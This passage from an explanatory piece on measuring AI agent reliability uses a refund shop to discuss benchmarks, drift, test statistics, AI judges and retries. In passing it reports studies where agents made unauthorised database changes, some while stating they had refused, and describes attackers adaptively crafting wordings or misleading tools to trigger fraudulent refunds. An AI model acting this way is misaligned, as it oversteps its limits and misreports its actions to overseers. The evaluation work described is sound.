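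Later models show no clear advance on airline tasks. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many providers, publishes agents' scores on a successor to the test that Rabanser and colleagues used. On November 20, 2026, its *τ²-Bench* page still listed GPT-5.1 first, with 80.0%, a year after OpenAI released that model. A copy of the table on Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.2% (standard deviation 1.3 points) and Claude Opus 5 at 78.8% (standard deviation 2.1 points).

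These scores don't show that agents have stopped improving. Models released a year apart all score close to 80%, but the test itself may be limiting their scores, for instance because some of its tasks are faulty. OpenRouter says it chose this benchmark to compare providers, not models' capabilities. The averages also don't show whether a model fails the same fifth of tasks every time.

The newer results therefore don't overturn the study's main finding that a model that does better on public tests may not be more consistent at a particular job. Before changing models, the refund shop should follow Toloka's advice and run the old and new models on the same tasks. It could have each agent process a copy of last month's requests several times, then compare the final records and check for duplicate payments.

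## What does it take to handle the full variety of real requests?

Most of a shop's refund requests involve one damaged item, bought by card and reported within a few days. An agent can handle these routine requests almost perfectly and still do badly on the rest, such as a gift returned by someone who didn't buy it. As volume grows, the shop receives more of these unusual requests, and more kinds of them.

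### An average over kinds of request

An agent's overall failure rate is an average of its failure rates on each kind of request, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here w is the share of requests that are of a given kind, and p is the agent's failure rate on that kind. Suppose 95% of the shop's requests are routine and 5% are unusual, and the agent fails on 0.2% of the routine requests and 16% of the unusual ones. The overall failure rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16%, or about 1%.

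| | Routine requests a day | Failures | Unusual requests a day | Failures | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mix | 4,750 | 9.5 | 250 | 40 | 0.99% |
| Twice as many unusual requests | 4,500 | 9 | 500 | 80 | 1.78% |

Four-fifths of the failures come from the one-twentieth of requests that are unusual. If that share of requests doubles, perhaps in January when people return presents, the shop has 89 failures a day instead of about 50, although the agent hasn't changed. Even if the agent's failure rates had fallen to 0.15% on ordinary requests and 14% on unusual ones, the shop would still have 77 failures a day.

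A larger operation also receives more kinds of request. Suppose the unusual 5% of requests consists of 500 kinds, each of which accounts for one request in 10,000. A 20-day pilot with 100 requests a day would receive only about 90 of these kinds. At 5,000 requests a day, the agent would receive nearly all 500 in the same 20 days. A successful pilot is therefore weak evidence that the agent can handle the other 410.

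### Wording, format and language

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four office tasks based on 420 IT problems: summarising support cases, summarising chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details from messages. The researchers changed one thing at a time and compared each new answer with the original, mostly using GPT-4.1 as a judge. A score of 85 means that in 15% of comparisons, both the content and the quality of the answer changed.

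| What changed | Average score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt twice) | 94.3 | |
| Spelling, punctuation, tone or wording | 85.5 | 8.8 |
| Output format, such as JSON or XML | 84.0 | 10.3 |
| Input in one language, answer in another | 82.1 | 12.3 |
| Prompt and answer both translated | 79.2 | 15.1 |
| Order of the parts of the prompt | 76.3 | 18.0 |

The largest fall in the score came from changing the order of the prompt, which the shop controls and its customers do not. The shop should therefore retest its agent after rearranging the instructions, even if every word stays the same. A fall in the score is not the same as a rise in the failure rate, because the score also drops when a change makes an answer better.

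The averages hide large differences between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost only 2.6 points when the wording changed. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, came third overall but scored 58 in YAML, a common data format, compared with 96 in Markdown. A company that needed YAML could not rely on the model's overall score.

Other evidence gives less reason to trust the strongest models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing the prompts on six multiple-choice tests hurt commercial frontier models about as much as models with downloadable weights. *perturber* (2026) cites a finding by Romanou and colleagues that a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. The shop could therefore pick the wrong model if it compares candidates only on tidy text.

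### Missing, contradictory and irrelevant information

A customer who has bought two blenders may write only that "the blender" is broken, and the agent should ask which one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a study called NoisyToolBench in which models tended to invent a plausible value for a missing detail instead of asking. Contradictions cause a similar problem. If the message describes a blender but gives the order number of a kettle, the agent can fill in every field using either the description or the order number and refund the wrong item without triggering an error.

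Requests can also contain unnecessary text. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 21,000 characters of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, and corrected the results for chance variation. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any benchmark, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 4 to 12 points. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell by 2.1 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 26 points.

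The averages barely moved because the nonsense also improved some answers. The affected questions differed from model to model, so a list of risky questions for one model would be of little use for another. The researchers mostly switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. More reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Suppose long email threads made the refund agent fail on 25 requests it would normally get right and succeed on 25 it would normally get wrong. Its failure rate would still be 1%, and because Rabanser and colleagues' robustness formula compares averages, the agent would get a perfect score. But 25 customers would receive the wrong amount because of text unrelated to their refund. The shop can detect this only by comparing results request by request.

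### Difficult customers and unfamiliar work

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) tested agents on 157 τ-bench scenarios and 89 travel-booking scenarios, running each four times. The simulated customers asked for services the agent couldn't provide, changed the subject or became impatient. Impatience did less harm than the other behaviours, although it made every model apologise far more. Changing the subject hurt the small model GPT-4.1-nano because it often ignored the new topic, the customer complained, and the agent used up its 30 permitted steps before finishing the task.

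*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 580 tasks in ten fields. Its simulated customers have emotions such as anger or anxiety and can leave if the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions. The agent GLM-5.3 completed an average of 31.7% of tasks in all three attempts when one AI model played the customer, and 66.5% when another did. A shop that tests its agent on simulated customers therefore can't treat the result as a forecast for real ones.

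Results also varied widely by field. With the first simulated customer, GLM-5.3 completed 62% of basketball tasks in all three attempts but only 2.9% of telecom tasks. The average was 31.7%, so a phone company that relied on it would have expected the model to complete about 11 times as many tasks reliably as it did.

How an agent reaches its tools can matter just as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes. For work on websites and computer screens, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. On one screen-based benchmark, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

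Those models date from early 2025 or before, and METR found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as the others, so the absolute lengths are out of date. METR also had to estimate many of the human times. But the gap is large enough that results from one kind of work may not hold for another. If the shop's agent reads orders through a software interface but clicks through a courier's website to confirm a delivery, the shop should test the two tasks separately.

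### Changed tools

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested how well agents perform when their tools change. They took 123 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They then had an AI model edit the tools' code as real developers do, such as by adding a tool or changing a parameter. On 201 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower with the changed tools and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 14.4% lower. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance seriously, while removing redundant tools made almost no difference.

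Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) found the same pattern in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* when they tested the changes separately. On 300 conversations, outdated examples in the tool descriptions lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, by 1.3 percentage points, renamed fields lowered it by 0.7, and one extra tool with a similar description lowered it by 4.7. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, it should retest ordinary refunds too, because the agent may start to confuse the two. These results overstate the danger for a shop with a better model. On a different test, a combination of changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 86.5% to 84%.

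Websites also change. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions ranging from early web designs to modern ones, with the same 231 goals on every version. An agent based on the small model Qwen-3 VL 8B completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it worked from labelled screenshots. When the same model read the page's code instead, it completed between 20.4% and 27.8%. People completed about 97% on every version.

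### Drift

*Drift* is change over time that makes earlier test results out of date. It can change how common each kind of request is or how often the agent fails on it. If the shop's failure rate rises to 1.8%, the share of unusual requests may have doubled, or the agent may now fail on 32% of them instead of 16%. The shop needs more people to handle unusual requests in the first case and has to find what broke in the second. Because the overall rate is the same in both, the shop has to track the failure rate for each kind of request.

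LinkedIn's support agent works in dozens of languages, and almost everything around it changes. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes as new products, new and withdrawn help articles, refreshed search indexes, revised prompts, new models and changed tools.

A tool can change even when an agent keeps using the same version number. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent the same queries to 59 published tools repeatedly over 11 weeks. Seven gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. If every tool had that 7-in-59 chance of changing, an agent with five tools would have a 47% chance that at least one changed in 11 weeks. These were community-published tools, and a payment company's interface is probably more stable.

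Chen and colleagues turned this check into a safeguard. It records a trusted tool's answers to a set of queries, later repeats a random selection, and blocks the tool if the answers differ too much. In a test with tampered tools, the safeguard cut the number of tasks that used corrupted data from 15 to 9 out of 16. The agent's success score was the same either way, so it would not have revealed the problem. The safeguard missed two tools whose changes did not affect the answers to any of the stored queries.

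The refund shop could run 50 queries with known answers on its order database every morning. It would need to choose the queries well, because some answers change for harmless reasons. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) tests whether drift detectors catch changes that break an agent's instructions and ignore changes that don't.

### Testing for variety

The shop can start with a test set sorted by kind of request. A random sample of 1,000 past requests would include about 50 unusual ones, and the agent would fail on about eight of them. A set of 500 ordinary and 500 unusual requests would give the shop about 80 failures on unusual requests to learn from. The shop can then weight the results by each kind's share of real traffic and recalculate the overall failure rate whenever the mix changes. The test set will still miss any kind of request that nobody thought to include.

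A shop whose agent handles refunds can get more tests by generating variations of past requests. The tool *perturber* offers 68 kinds of change in 11 families, such as typing errors and altered formatting. None of these should alter the meaning, so the agent should pay the same refund for every version. The shop can see that two answers disagree without knowing the right amount. Applying every kind of change to 200 past requests can therefore provide 13,600 tests.

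This method can't catch an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time. It also depends on the changes preserving the meaning. GPT-4o's rewordings in Rabanser and colleagues' study may not always have done so. *perturber* checks for this and found two defects in its own transformations. Generated test tasks need checking too. Singh and colleagues reviewed all 580 of theirs by hand and corrected 101.

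The shop should also test small changes that make a different answer correct, such as a delivery date just past the refund deadline. An agent that refunds everyone would pass every rewording test but fail this one.

Replaying real traffic brings in combinations that nobody would think to generate, such as a misspelled message in Spanish about two orders. LinkedIn replays old support conversations with customers' identities removed and adds invented edge cases. In one replay, fewer than 0.1% of its agent's answers contained a claim that the help articles didn't support. But the test used only 100 conversations, each run several times, and repeated runs show how consistent an agent is without adding new situations.

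A replay also can't show how a customer would have answered a question that the old agent never asked. LinkedIn therefore randomly assigned live users to the old or new system for two weeks. The new system sent requests to the right place 30.6 percentage points more often. It combined new prompts, a new way of searching articles and continuous evaluation, so the trial doesn't show which of them helped most.

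### Reducing the variety

The shop can also reduce the variety of requests that reach the agent by using a filter to send unusual ones to staff. If the filter caught every unusual request, the agent's failures would drop from about 50 a day to 9.5. At five minutes each, the 250 diverted requests would take staff about 21 hours a day, or three people's work. In practice, the filter would make mistakes. If it caught 90% of unusual requests and wrongly diverted 2% of routine ones, staff would receive 320 requests a day and the agent would still fail on about 13, assuming it failed on the missed unusual requests as often as before.

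Refusing out-of-scope requests takes less work, but it is only suitable for things the shop doesn't do, such as repairs. A customer with an odd but valid refund claim should get the money, so refusing that claim is a failure. The shop has to test for unjustified refusals and for attempts to provide services it doesn't offer.

Input validation means automatically checking data before the agent acts on it, for instance that the order number exists and every required field has a value. Software can check the agent's requests to its tools in the same way. A system by Chattopadhyay and colleagues checks each request, sends any error back to the model and allows one repair. On a 200-question test with changed tools, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 58% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply repeating the request raised accuracy by only two points. The repair helped Llama 4 Scout much less, which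 often left out the tool's name.

Such checks miss errors that look valid. On the 300 conversations, 22 of Qwen's 85 wrong requests were correctly formed, so the software let them through. In the refund shop, the wrong blender has a valid order number. Agents often miss these errors too, as they did with truncated data in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*.

Ordinary fixed code can do the steps that need no judgment, such as calculating the refund amount and checking for an earlier refund, and it does them the same way however the customer words the request. It doesn't help the agent choose the right order or interpret the policy, and it goes wrong if a system it relies on changes. *SKILL.nb* (2026) tests saved workflows for this problem by upgrading GitLab, a platform for software projects, while keeping the same data. If a payment system stopped accepting requests in the old format, the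 shop's code would fail with an error. If the system began to read amounts in cents instead of dollars, the code would refund a customer 90 cents for a $90 blender without reporting an error.

### Narrow agents or general ones?

A narrow agent meets fewer kinds of request, so a company can test a larger share of them. It also needs fewer tools, and extra tools confused the agents in both studies of changed tools. Albayaydh and colleagues found substantial progress on narrow coding tasks but persistent failures on plans that must satisfy many conditions at once. Companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since Lorica reports that agents in real use generally work within clear boundaries. At the power company Duke Energy, for example, agents coordinate simulations for grid planning, while engineers review the results and make the decisions.

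But if an agent's scope is narrowed, something else must handle the requests it excludes. If the shop's unusual requests fall into 500 kinds, writing a rule for each is impractical, so a person or a more general agent has to handle them. Lorica also cites Nick Ung of the ride-hailing company Lyft, who warns that overly scripted workflows can stop agents from handling situations their developers didn't foresee.

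Ishmam and Marino found that narrow training can make an agent worse at handling change. Without extra training, the small model Qwen-3 4B completed 23% of tasks on the newest versions of the study's websites. After training on a single older version, it completed only 13% or 18%, depending on the version. After training on all five older versions, it completed about 30%. The model is far weaker than a commercial one, but the comparison suggests that agents handle change better if their training included some variety.

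Both arguments are persuasive because an agent can understand a wide range of requests even when the actions it may take are tightly restricted. Lyft sends sensitive cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step for the rest. Similarly, the refund agent could read any message in any language and work out which order the customer means, while fixed code limits the payment to what that customer paid. The limits can be looser where mistakes do little harm, as when an agent sorts messages into folders.

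### Requests chosen by an attacker

An average failure rate counts each kind of request in proportion to how often it normally arrives, but an attacker can send only the kind that makes the agent fail. Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist. Ordinary customers would use it by chance about once every 20 days, too rarely to noticeably change the failure rate. An attacker could try many variations, learn from each refusal, and then send the successful wording 500 times in a day. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which attackers added misleading tools and adapted them over ten rounds, after which only about 20% of an agent's tool choices could still be guaranteed correct. A low average failure rate therefore gives the shop little protection from fraud. The shop needs limits that hold whatever the message says, such as payment software that rejects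 any refund without a matching order.

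## How can a low failure rate be shown to be real?

A test without failures only puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. That limit depends on how many tasks the agent attempted and whether somebody judged each outcome correctly.

### The rule of three

Suppose the refund agent has a failure rate p, and the shop tests it on n refunds that succeed or fail independently. The chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set that chance to 5%:

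(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent handles 300 test refunds without a failure, the shop using it can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent with a higher rate would get through the test less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the upper limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of tasks.

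| Limit to prove | Clean refunds needed | Time at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | under 2 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 20,000 (large payment to the wrong person) | 60,000 | 12 days |
| 1 in 500,000 (personal data sent to a stranger) | 1.5 million | 300 days |

These times assume someone checks every outcome. At two minutes each, checking 30,000 refunds would take 1,000 hours. A single failure raises the number of refunds required from 30,000 to about 47,000.

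An agent also has to fail much less often than the limit allows to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 10,000 refunds has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 without a failure, while one that fails once in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

The refunds must be a fair sample of real traffic, so running the same 300 requests 100 times each would not be enough. Six days of traffic can also miss a fault that affects whole days. If one day in 50 is bad, there is an 89% chance that six days in a row will all be good. To show that bad days are rarer than one in 50, the shop would need about 150 good days.

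Running each test only once can miss failures that happen on only some runs. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks in simulated business systems and compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes. No model did damage on every run of any task. Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task sometimes led to damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time. A second group of models had only five such combinations, too few to confirm the figure. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage on just one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a tester would need to run the task 18 times for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

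### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

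Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could extrapolate from a program's steady improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that requirements for critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that developers of the most critical software don't usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets them. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult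 to demonstrate this way.

The refund agent is much easier to test than a flight computer, which may process ten inputs a second. The shop can run many copies of the agent on old requests at once and might finish 30,000 test refunds in an afternoon, but deciding whether each refund was right would take longer. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking a program's answers often takes much longer than running it.

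They also treat a repaired program as a new program. If the shop changes models halfway through a clean test of 30,000 refunds, only 15,000 of them count for the new model, which supports a limit of one failure in 5,000 rather than one in 10,000. A shop that changes its model or prompt every month can collect at most 150,000 refunds from each version, enough to prove a failure rate below one in 50,000 if none fail. That rate is still ten times the limit for data leaks, so the shop also needs safeguards that don't depend on the agent, such as a filter for outgoing messages.

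Earlier results should still count for something after a small edit to a prompt, since most of the agent's behaviour is probably unchanged. But the shop has to judge how much they count, and that is easy to get wrong. Anthropic tested word limits for Claude Code internally for weeks before a broader evaluation showed a 3% drop.

If developers repair the agent after a failure and rerun the same test, a clean result shows only that the repair worked on those requests. To estimate the new failure rate, they need requests they did not use while making the repair.

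### Faults in the test itself

Faulty test tasks are one reason METR publishes no 99% time horizon. Even a perfect agent can fail them, so they create a minimum measured failure rate that more runs cannot lower.

In public tests, that floor can be very high. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had found errors in the other 24. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did their own audit before learning of that one, and reported it in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). They first checked tasks that almost every agent failed or that better agents did worse on, since both patterns suggest a faulty task. They found problems in 25 tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without these tasks, the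 average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, so even careful reviewers can disagree about what counts as an error. Only 21 tasks passed both audits. Kirgis and colleagues looked only for runs that the benchmark had wrongly marked as failures, so their correction could raise scores but not lower them.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for both runs that were wrongly failed and runs that were wrongly passed. Three experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tests of tool use and disagreed with the official grade on 92 of them. On the retail part of τ²-bench, the grader had wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three. In one wrongly passed run, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a person without processing either one. The grader passed the run because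 the task's answer key did not require a return and the database was unchanged, as expected.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran one 95-task test 23 times with the same setup, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. An AI judge that writes new grading criteria for each run probably contributed to the spread, but the test's small size may explain most of it. If every task had an independent 69% chance of passing, the scores would have a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was 5.4. The researchers offer their own benchmark as an alternative, so they have an interest in finding faults in existing ones.

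A shop can lower the floor by having people check its test tasks. Singh and colleagues also had a person attempt selected tasks that the models had failed every time. The person completed them, so the tasks were possible.

### When the judge makes more mistakes than the agent

Checking thousands of outcomes by hand is expensive, so many developers use an AI model as a judge. Suppose the shop has cut its failure rate to 0.5%, and its judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of successes. Over two days, the agent handles 10,000 refunds:

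| | Refunds | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 45 |
| Successes | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

Only 45 of the 244 flags, or 18%, are right. Successes so outnumber failures that even a small rate of judge errors on them produces most of the flags. If the shop counted every flag as a failure, it would estimate a failure rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true rate. Halving the true rate to 0.25% would lower the estimate only to 2.22%, and a perfect agent would still appear to fail 2% of the time.

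The shop can correct for a judge's known errors:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate).

Here that gives (2.44% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 0.5%. But if the shop mistakenly estimated the false-flag rate at 2.4%, it would get about 0.05%, ten times too low. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to check about 75,000 correct refunds. If they checked that many randomly chosen refunds instead, they could measure the failure rate directly and more precisely.

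The judge is more useful for deciding which refunds staff should check. Among the 122 refunds it flags each day, staff would find 22 or 23 of the day's 25 failures. Among 122 refunds picked at random, they would usually find one or none. The judge still misses two or three failures a day, and the shop can estimate that number only by checking some of the refunds the judge passed.

A judge that works well on one set of tasks can be nearly useless on another. Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the faulty tasks in τ-bench. Their own audit had classed 25 tasks as faulty and 25 as sound. The model flagged 24 of the faulty tasks and 9 of the sound ones. Most of its flags were right because half of the tasks were faulty. If only one task in 200 had been faulty, about one flag in 76 would have been right at the same error rates.

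An AI judge can also miss failures if it reads only the conversation. In Khurdi's tests, models from one family made a change that needed prior approval while stating that they had refused. A judge reading only the conversation would have recorded a safe refusal, but the database showed the change. The shop should therefore compare its payment and order records with the correct result wherever it can, and use an AI judge for what the records don't show, such as whether the message to the customer was accurate.

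### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A test usually records whether one answer to each query was bad. But the same query can produce many different answers, so a query that passes may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a bad answer or a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues estimate that chance, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method has four steps:

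1. Take a few hundred queries of the kind that the model will receive in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line.
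4. Fit the line and extend it to rarer queries, such as the riskiest one in 90,000.

For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and if the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60, even though none of the first 1,000 exceeded one in 10,000.

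To check their forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each behaviour. Most asked for information that a model should refuse to give. From 900 queries, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they give false reassurance. The researchers' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

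They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The refund shop could not use such a forecast to enforce its limit on data leaks, because a predicted rate of one leak every 100 days could mean an actual rate of one every five days. It could still use the method to find which kinds of request come closest to causing a leak.

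The line depends on only ten queries, so one unusual query can shift the forecast. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries, which is unsafe if attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues used models from 2024, which newer ones have since replaced, and mostly examined single answers rather than tasks with many steps.

The amount of computation needed is another obstacle for agents. For most of the experiments, the researchers chose one specific bad answer and calculated the model's probability of producing it, which takes a single pass through the model. A refund can go wrong in too many ways for that, so the shop would have to run each request repeatedly. Running 900 requests 100 times each takes 90,000 runs, the same number as trying 90,000 different requests once each.

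Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer runs. They alter the model's internal activity so that bad answers become more common, collect answers from the altered model, and give each bad answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

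Adding up the weights of the bad answers and dividing by the total number of answers gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are bad, and each was 1,000 times less likely under the original, so each has a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no bad ones.

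On five small models, the method's estimates roughly matched those based on 10,000 ordinary answers, but it needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues then reworded each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the model. For one request, the chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate will be low when another customer words the same request differently.

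They also used some of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the others, with good results. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request almost certainly appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk for entirely new requests would be a harder test. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a model does not have, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise bad answers. The researchers outline an extension to longer conversations but have tested only single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

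### Checking the agent in use

Before launching a new version, the shop can run it alongside the old one. Both receive every request, but only the old version can pay customers, while the new one writes its results to a copy of the records. Staff then check only the refunds on which the two disagree. If the new version corrects 30 of the old version's 50 daily failures and gets 20 other refunds wrong, staff have 50 disagreements to check instead of 5,000 refunds. One day's difference could be luck, but 210 corrections against 140 new errors after a week almost certainly isn't. This comparison misses refunds that both versions get wrong in the same way, so it shows which version is better but not how often either one fails.

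The shop can then give the new version a small share of real traffic. At 1%, it handles 50 refunds a day, and staff can check them all in under two hours. If its true failure rate is 4% instead of 1%, staff would expect about 14 failures in the first week instead of three or four. If the shop withdraws the new version when it reaches eight failures within that week, it would stop a version with a 4% rate 97% of the time and wrongly stop one with a 1% rate about 3% of the time. The bad version would typically reach eight failures in about four days. In a full launch, it would have mishandled about 800 refunds in the same time.

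Running the new version on 1% of traffic for a week covers only 350 refunds. Even if all of them succeed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.9% on the failure rate. Another week without failures at 10% of traffic, or 3,500 refunds, would lower that limit to about one in 1,200. Each increase in the new version's share of traffic lets the shop detect rarer failures, but also exposes more customers to them.

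After the launch, random audits show whether the failure rate stays low. To estimate a rate p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the shop needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

audits. For a rate near 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 1,520 refunds, or 15 days at 100 audits a day. Halving the margin would take four times as many.

If the shop mainly wants to know when something has gone wrong, it can set an alarm instead. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 audits find ten failures on average. An alarm set at 16 failures would go off by chance about 5% of the time and would catch a doubling of the failure rate about 84% of the time. But 1,000 audits take ten days, and an agent with a 2% failure rate mishandles 1,000 refunds in that time.

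The shop can estimate the failure rate more precisely with the same 100 daily audits by choosing 50 routine requests and 50 unusual ones and weighting the results, as with the test set described earlier. This would narrow the margin of error after ten days from about 0.6 percentage points to 0.4, given the agent's failure rates on the two kinds of request. The auditors must work out the right refund themselves, because tired reviewers easily approve a plausible summary.

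Random audits are too slow for the rarest failures. Showing that leaks are within the limit would take 1.5 million checks without finding one, or 41 years at 100 checks a day. It makes more sense to check every large payment and scan every outgoing message for other customers' details.

The shop should repeat its tests after every change to the model, prompt or tools. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend retesting over time, because an agent can become less reliable when its surroundings change. The shop could run 500 requests with known answers every week, even if nobody has announced a change, and have software compare the agent's records with the correct ones. If the agent's success rate fell from 99% to 96%, it would fail on about 20 of the 500 requests instead of five. The shop should add new requests regularly, because developers will gradually adapt the agent to the existing ones.

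## How far do retries, votes and automatic checks reduce failures?

The refund shop can prevent some of its 50 daily failures without a better model. It can run failed requests again, check the agent's results, or have several copies of the agent vote on each decision. These methods work well against random errors but help much less when a failure has a lasting cause, because the second attempt, the checker or the other voters may fail for the same reason.

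### Trying again

Suppose that 20 of the 50 failures are loud, and that 16 of those come from temporary faults such as timeouts. If a retry succeeds 90% of the time after a temporary fault, one retry per request fixes about 14 failures, and three retries fix nearly all 16. The shop still has 34 failures a day. Four are requests that the agent can't complete however often it tries. The other 30 are silent, so nothing triggers a retry.

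A retry can also do harm. When the payment system times out at step 10, the shop can't tell whether the customer's $90 refund went through. If it did, a retry sends another $90 and turns a correct refund into a silent failure. Repeating a search for an order is harmless, but the shop should repeat a payment only if the payment system can detect duplicates.

### What a checker leaves behind

To do anything about silent failures, the shop needs a checker, which examines each result and accepts or rejects it. The share of tasks that end in an undetected failure is then

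failure rate × share of failures that the checker misses.

If the checker misses 10% of failures, 0.1% of the shop's tasks fail undetected, or five a day. This formula comes from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), where the miss rate is the share of the agent's actual errors that the checker misses. A checker that catches 90% of planted mistakes, such as empty fields, may catch a much smaller share of the plausible mistakes that a good agent makes.

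Rejecting a wrong result doesn't correct it. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a mathematical model of systems made of several agents, calculate what happens if every rejected result gets one retry:

remaining failure rate = e(1 − q) + e × q × f.

Here e is the original failure rate, q is the share of failures that the checker catches, and f is the chance that the retry fails too. If e is 1%, q is 90% and the retry is as good as a first attempt, the failure rate drops to about 0.11%, or five or six failures a day. But if 40 of the 50 daily failures come from requests that the agent always gets wrong, f is about 80%, and the shop still has 41 failures a day. The checker flags 36 of those 41, so staff can deal with them.

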